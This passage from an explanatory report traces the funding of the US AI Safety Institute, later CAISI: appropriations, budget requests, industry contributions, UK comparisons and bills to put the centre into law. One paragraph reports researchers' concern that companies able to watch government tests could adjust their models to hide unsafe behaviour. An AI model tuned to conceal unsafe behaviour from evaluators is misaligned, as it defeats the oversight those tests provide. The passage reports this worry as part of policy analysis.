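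Lawmakers who have since considered moving the centre out of NIST have had other reasons. Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) that a House bill called for a study of such a move. Two people familiar with the discussions said that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth might conflict with the centre's concern for safety.

Buildings would matter more if the government wanted to examine a frontier model's weights directly, because it would have to protect them from theft, possibly by a foreign government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a much larger version of the centre with its own secure computing facility. The memo cites an estimate that testing would take only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models.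 Security would still make the testing expensive. The memo estimates that the whole organisation would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and another $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

An institute with $10 million could not have built anything like that, and NIST had little to lend it. NIST's facilities office wanted a new data centre in Gaithersburg, combined with a parking garage, but ranked it eighth among its building priorities.

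### British money and American companies

The British government had given its institute much more. If the British institute was spending about £50 million a year, as Gregory Allen said when he interviewed Kelly, it had roughly six times the American institute's budget. TIME's ratio of about ten to one is misleading because it compares £100 million ($127 million) for several years with American funding for one. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* describes the £100 million as secure until 2030, while its American figure of $10 million covers only 2024/25. Transformer's comparison for 2026 gives the British institute almost six times the funding of the American centre and more than three times the staff.

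By May 2024 the British institute had used its money to hire more than 30 technical researchers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and TIME reported that some had come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had also announced an office in San Francisco, where it would recruit the same kind of people Kelly was looking for. By January 2025 its staff had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, and had published a testing tool that other governments and companies used. The American institute had published only the two tests it ran jointly with the British.

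Small budgets did not obviously make the American work worse. The Federation of American Scientists' memo, which argued for far more money, still credited the centre with consistently rigorous evaluations. The effect on quantity is easier to see. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in safety documents for several of their 2026 models, listed weaknesses that the British institute had found but none that the American centre had found. However, the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that June, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

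With so little to spend, NIST accepted help from the industry. The Post reported that Amazon was contributing $5 million of computing resources to the institute and that Microsoft was offering teams of engineers. Some people in the AI field told the Post they feared the companies would gain too much influence. Amazon's contribution was worth half of the institute's $10 million. The first two companies whose models the institute tested were Anthropic, in which Amazon was a major investor, and OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor.

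Donated computing power is much the same whoever provides it, though an agency that relies on it may hesitate to annoy the donor. Engineers supplied by a company pose a different risk, because they could learn what the tests contain or influence what they measure. British officials negotiated over this danger. Some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour, so the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. The Daily Caller's summary does not say what Microsoft's engineers were to do, but help with general software would be much less worrying than help with the tests.

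A bigger appropriation would have let the institute buy its own computing and hire its own engineers, but it would still have depended on the companies because they owned the models. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that his colleagues wanted "to preserve our relationships with labs", and that this was hard to avoid when companies cooperated voluntarily. The British institute often kept its results private, citing security and intellectual property, and did not always disclose whether companies had acted on them.

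## What Raimondo asked Congress for and what it granted

Raimondo asked Congress for a bigger appropriation in May 2024, when the institute was already operating on its first $10 million. The White House had drafted its 2024 budget before the institute existed, so four senators made the public request for that $10 million. On 5 January 2024, the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote to the leaders of the subcommittee that handles the Commerce Department's funding. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), they called the institute a "cost-effective strategy" for keeping America ahead in AI. They understood that NIST would use some of the money to hire experts in model evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the rest to fund a joint research centre and a consortium of companies and outside groups.

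Congress passed the 2024 funding bill in March and allowed NIST to use "up to $10 million" to establish the institute. In a Senate Democrats' announcement, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said "I fought for this funding" and described it as a down payment. The four senators welcomed the money in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, but left out the words "up to".

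Neither announcement identified the source of the money. Szakal's slides describe it as a "reprogramming" of NIST's basic research funding, meaning NIST moved existing money and its total did not rise. Congress raised earmarks in the same research account from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. That increase was 16 times the most the institute could receive, although Congress cut construction earmarks by even more. Money was tight in 2024, but appropriators could have found $10 million for the institute if they had wanted to.

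In July the institute got another $10 million without a new vote in Congress. The money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for better technology across the government. GSA, the federal procurement agency, said in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate an AI system before using it, and that a central testing service could save them billions of dollars. GSA did not show how it had reached that estimate. Locascio said the money would "build the foundation" of the institute and speed up its work on tests.

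This investment may have doubled the money available to the institute, to $20 million, but it was a one-time sum rather than an annual budget. The board had justified it mainly as help for agencies that wanted to use AI. Those agencies need to know whether a product works reliably for their purposes, which is different from testing whether frontier models can help with hacking or biology, though some of the same tools and staff could serve both.

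### The request for 2025

The White House published its 2025 budget on 11 March 2024, days after Congress settled the 2024 one. The administration requested roughly $3 billion for AI across the government, including $65 million for the Commerce Department, according to FedScoop's *From research to talent*. On 15 May, in *Statement of Gina M. Raimondo*, Raimondo (2024) asked the Senate subcommittee for "an additional $62.1 million" for the department's AI work. NIST, which she described as central to the department's efforts, would pay for guidelines and tests and have more to spend on the institute. She also asked for $8.9 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security to run the compulsory reporting under Biden's order, and an unstated amount for an AI policy lab at the department's telecommunications agency.

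AI came second among Raimondo's eight priorities, but it made up only about half of one per cent of the $11.4 billion in ordinary annual funding she requested for the department. She requested more for the Office of Space Commerce, $75.6 million, than for AI.

In a brief written argument, Raimondo said that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and that the department needed money to carry out central parts of the executive order, including tests for "potentially dangerous capabilities". Relying on the order made sense in 2024, because Biden had given her department the work and Congress had not funded it. But it also gave lawmakers a reason to drop the request if a later president revoked the order.

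Locascio made a broader case to the House a week later. She argued that people do not adopt technologies they distrust, so a country that cannot show its AI to be trustworthy will lose both the economic benefits and its lead. Officials would continue to make that argument under the next president. She also said NIST was on track to meet all its deadlines under the order, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute, Axios reported. Her examples of damage from the 2024 cuts came from other NIST work, such as electric vehicles and clinical and biological standards.

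Officials and reporters used several different figures for the AI request, and it is easy to mistake any of them for the institute's budget.

| Amount | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $65 million | White House budget, reported by FedScoop | AI work across the Commerce Department |
| $62.1 million | Raimondo | Additional money for AI across the department |
| $50.0 million | Locascio | NIST's work under the executive order, including the institute |
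| $47.7 million | Szakal | Increase for AI research, standards and testing at NIST, including the institute |

None of these is a budget for the institute alone, and neither Raimondo nor Locascio gave its share in her written testimony. If NIST's $47.7 million was part of Raimondo's $62.1 million, the rest of the department's AI money breaks down like this:

$62.1 million − $47.7 million − $8.9 million = $5.5 million

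That would have been left for the policy lab and anything else. The wording may explain the other differences. Raimondo and Szakal described their figures as additions, while the White House and Locascio gave plain sums, which may have included existing spending. On that reading, NIST was already spending $2.3 million on the work, the difference between $50.0 million and $47.7 million. But NIST had just decided to move up to $10 million to the institute, so the explanation works only if budget officials did not count that transfer as existing spending.

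Raimondo requested $311.5 million for NIST's buildings, which was five times the AI request and largely unrelated to it. More than half, $178.3 million, was to modernise one building where scientists calibrate radiation measurements, including those for mammogram doses. She wrote that about 63% of NIST's research facilities were in "poor or critical condition", stronger wording than the National Academies' finding that they failed to meet federal standards for acceptable buildings. She also estimated that the failing infrastructure increased researchers' downtime by 30 to 40% a year.

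### Supporters, spending caps and the stopgap

The request had wide support outside government. On 23 April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced that more than 80 organisations had asked Congress to fund NIST's AI request in full, rounding it to $48 million. They argued that the country could not govern AI effectively without technical standards and objective ways to test it. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir signed, as did Public Citizen, a consumer group that often campaigns against large companies, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. The American Civil Liberties Union also signed, a month after joining the letter in which 21 groups called the evidence for such risks speculative.

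These organisations could agree because nearly all had some use for better measurement. A civil rights group might want tests for bias, and a software company might want a federal standard it could show to customers. Companies also had reason to prefer voluntary testing to regulation. The letter is therefore good evidence that they supported NIST's work on AI, but weaker evidence that they supported the institute, because nobody had specified how much of the money it would get.

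Appropriators had to weigh the request against everything else in their bill, which also funded NASA, the Justice Department and the National Science Foundation. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 had capped total spending, so more for NIST meant less for something else. Szakal listed the act among the things to consider in planning the next budget, and his figures show why appropriators might have balked at this one. The request would have raised NIST's total by only 2.6%, from $1,460.0 million to $1,498.5 million. But it contained no earmarks. With earmarks removed from both years, the comparison is:

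$1,498.5 million − $1,157.0 million = $341.5 million

That is an increase of almost 30%, and lawmakers who wanted projects for their own states would have had to find money for those too. About two-thirds of the increase was for buildings and only a seventh was for AI. The spending caps are a fair defence of Congress's refusal to pay for the whole request, but a much weaker defence of its refusal to pay for the AI part.

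Axios reported in May that House Republicans were planning to cut NIST's budget by 6%. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that Congress talked about competing with China while cutting the agency's funding. That same month, a Senate working group set a goal of $32 billion a year for non-defence work on AI, more than 500 times what Raimondo had requested, but general enthusiasm for AI spending did not help her much with House appropriators.

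The Senate Appropriations Committee then fully funded NIST's request, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, while the House proposal was $83.5 million lower. The House proposal would have given NIST $1,415.0 million. If that figure includes earmarks, as it probably does, it was about 3% less than in 2024. The gap between the chambers was small enough to negotiate over, but Congress never settled it.

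Instead, a full-year continuing resolution became law on 15 March 2025. It kept the 2024 funding structure in place until the end of September, including the permission to spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, as Public Knowledge (2025) explained in a letter to appropriators. By then Raimondo had left office and Trump had revoked the order on which she had based her request. The resolution did not grant that request, but it was not an entirely bad result for the institute, which kept its existing funding under a new government that disliked Biden's AI policy.

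In a letter that May, Public Knowledge and 23 other signatories asked again for the $47.7 million. They relied on the previous administration's request because Trump's outline budget for 2026 had a single line for NIST and did not mention the agency's work on AI. Anthropic signed this letter, but Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not. Those three may not have been asked to sign, or they may have had other reasons.

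### A new name and the same ceiling

The stopgap preserved the institute's funding but did not establish it in law. Raimondo had created the institute by administrative decision, and her successor, Howard Lutnick, could remake it the same way. On 3 June 2025 he announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he presented the new centre as supportive of industry.

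Lutnick kept more of the institute's work than his language suggested. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which was close to the job Raimondo had given Christiano. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. If Congress had authorized the institute, he might still have made these changes, but he would probably have needed Congress to amend the name and duties set in law.

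Trump asked Congress to cut NIST's 2026 budget by $325 million. A House subcommittee instead voted to increase it by nearly $123 million, to $1.28 billion, MeriTalk reported. Congress settled on $1.85 billion in January 2026, after a record-long government shutdown. The House passed the bill 397 to 28 and the Senate passed it 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and the administration supported it.

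NIST's total rose by $392 million, some of it for lawmakers' own projects, but the centre's ceiling did not rise. In the explanatory statement, which sets out how an agency should divide its money, appropriators told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre. Because the centre's figure was only a maximum, the Commerce Department could spend $6 million on it and still be within the terms.

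These instructions have some force because the act gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as one agreed by negotiators from both chambers (U.S. Congress, 2026). According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies also may not reduce or reprogramme listed activities without the appropriations committees' approval. This makes it harder for a secretary to abolish the centre quietly and spend its money elsewhere. However, the instructions apply for only one fiscal year and do not give the centre permanent duties.

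The centre's supporters often wrote as if the $10 million were guaranteed. In a letter of 21 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories said Congress had "allocated" the sum to the centre, and asked for more in 2027. The 2025 letter had mentioned "public safety" and the misuse of AI. The new one emphasised American competitiveness and the Trump administration's AI plan more, and no company that builds frontier models signed it. Supporters had evidently adapted to the new government, as the centre had.

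### Bills to put the centre into law

Members of Congress had tried to establish the institute in law while Raimondo was still in office. In April 2024 Cantwell, Young, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced S. 4178 in the Senate, and in September Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9497 in the House. Committees approved both bills, but the bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

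Congress had reasonable grounds for waiting. Six members of the House Science Committee had already warned that research on AI safety was immature, and a flawed law is harder to correct than a flawed administrative decision. Those who feared that voluntary testing would become compulsory could also cite Raimondo's statement in November 2024 that a system the government could not certify should not be released. But the delay had drawbacks for both sides. Without a statute, Congress had no settled say over what the institute did, and any Commerce Secretary could expand its mission as easily as Lutnick had changed it.

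The same four senators, two Republicans and two Democrats, tried again on 26 February 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the text of their bill, has a part that would write into law the centre Raimondo had created, under the name that Lutnick, her Republican successor, gave it.

Obernolte's new House bill got further: the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text before the committee that week (House Science Committee, 2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law, giving the body its third name in three years.

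The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the existing ceiling. Obernolte himself called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Roll Call reported that Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress.

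His caution was understandable, but the argument was partly about money that the bill could not provide. Even if the bill authorized $100 million, appropriators could still give the centre $10 million, as they had three years running. The larger figure would mainly help the centre's supporters in later negotiations. The centre's duties and legal existence under the bill would matter more, because they would not depend on the next funding bill.

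Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also included the centre in a much larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. According to Roll Call, it would write the centre into law, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. That might attract companies that want a single national rule. It could also reduce support for the centre, since some lawmakers willing to fund model testing may be unwilling to give up their own state's AI laws.

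The centre's funding for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, was still unsettled on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was then still preparing its draft of the Commerce Department's funding bill for a committee vote.
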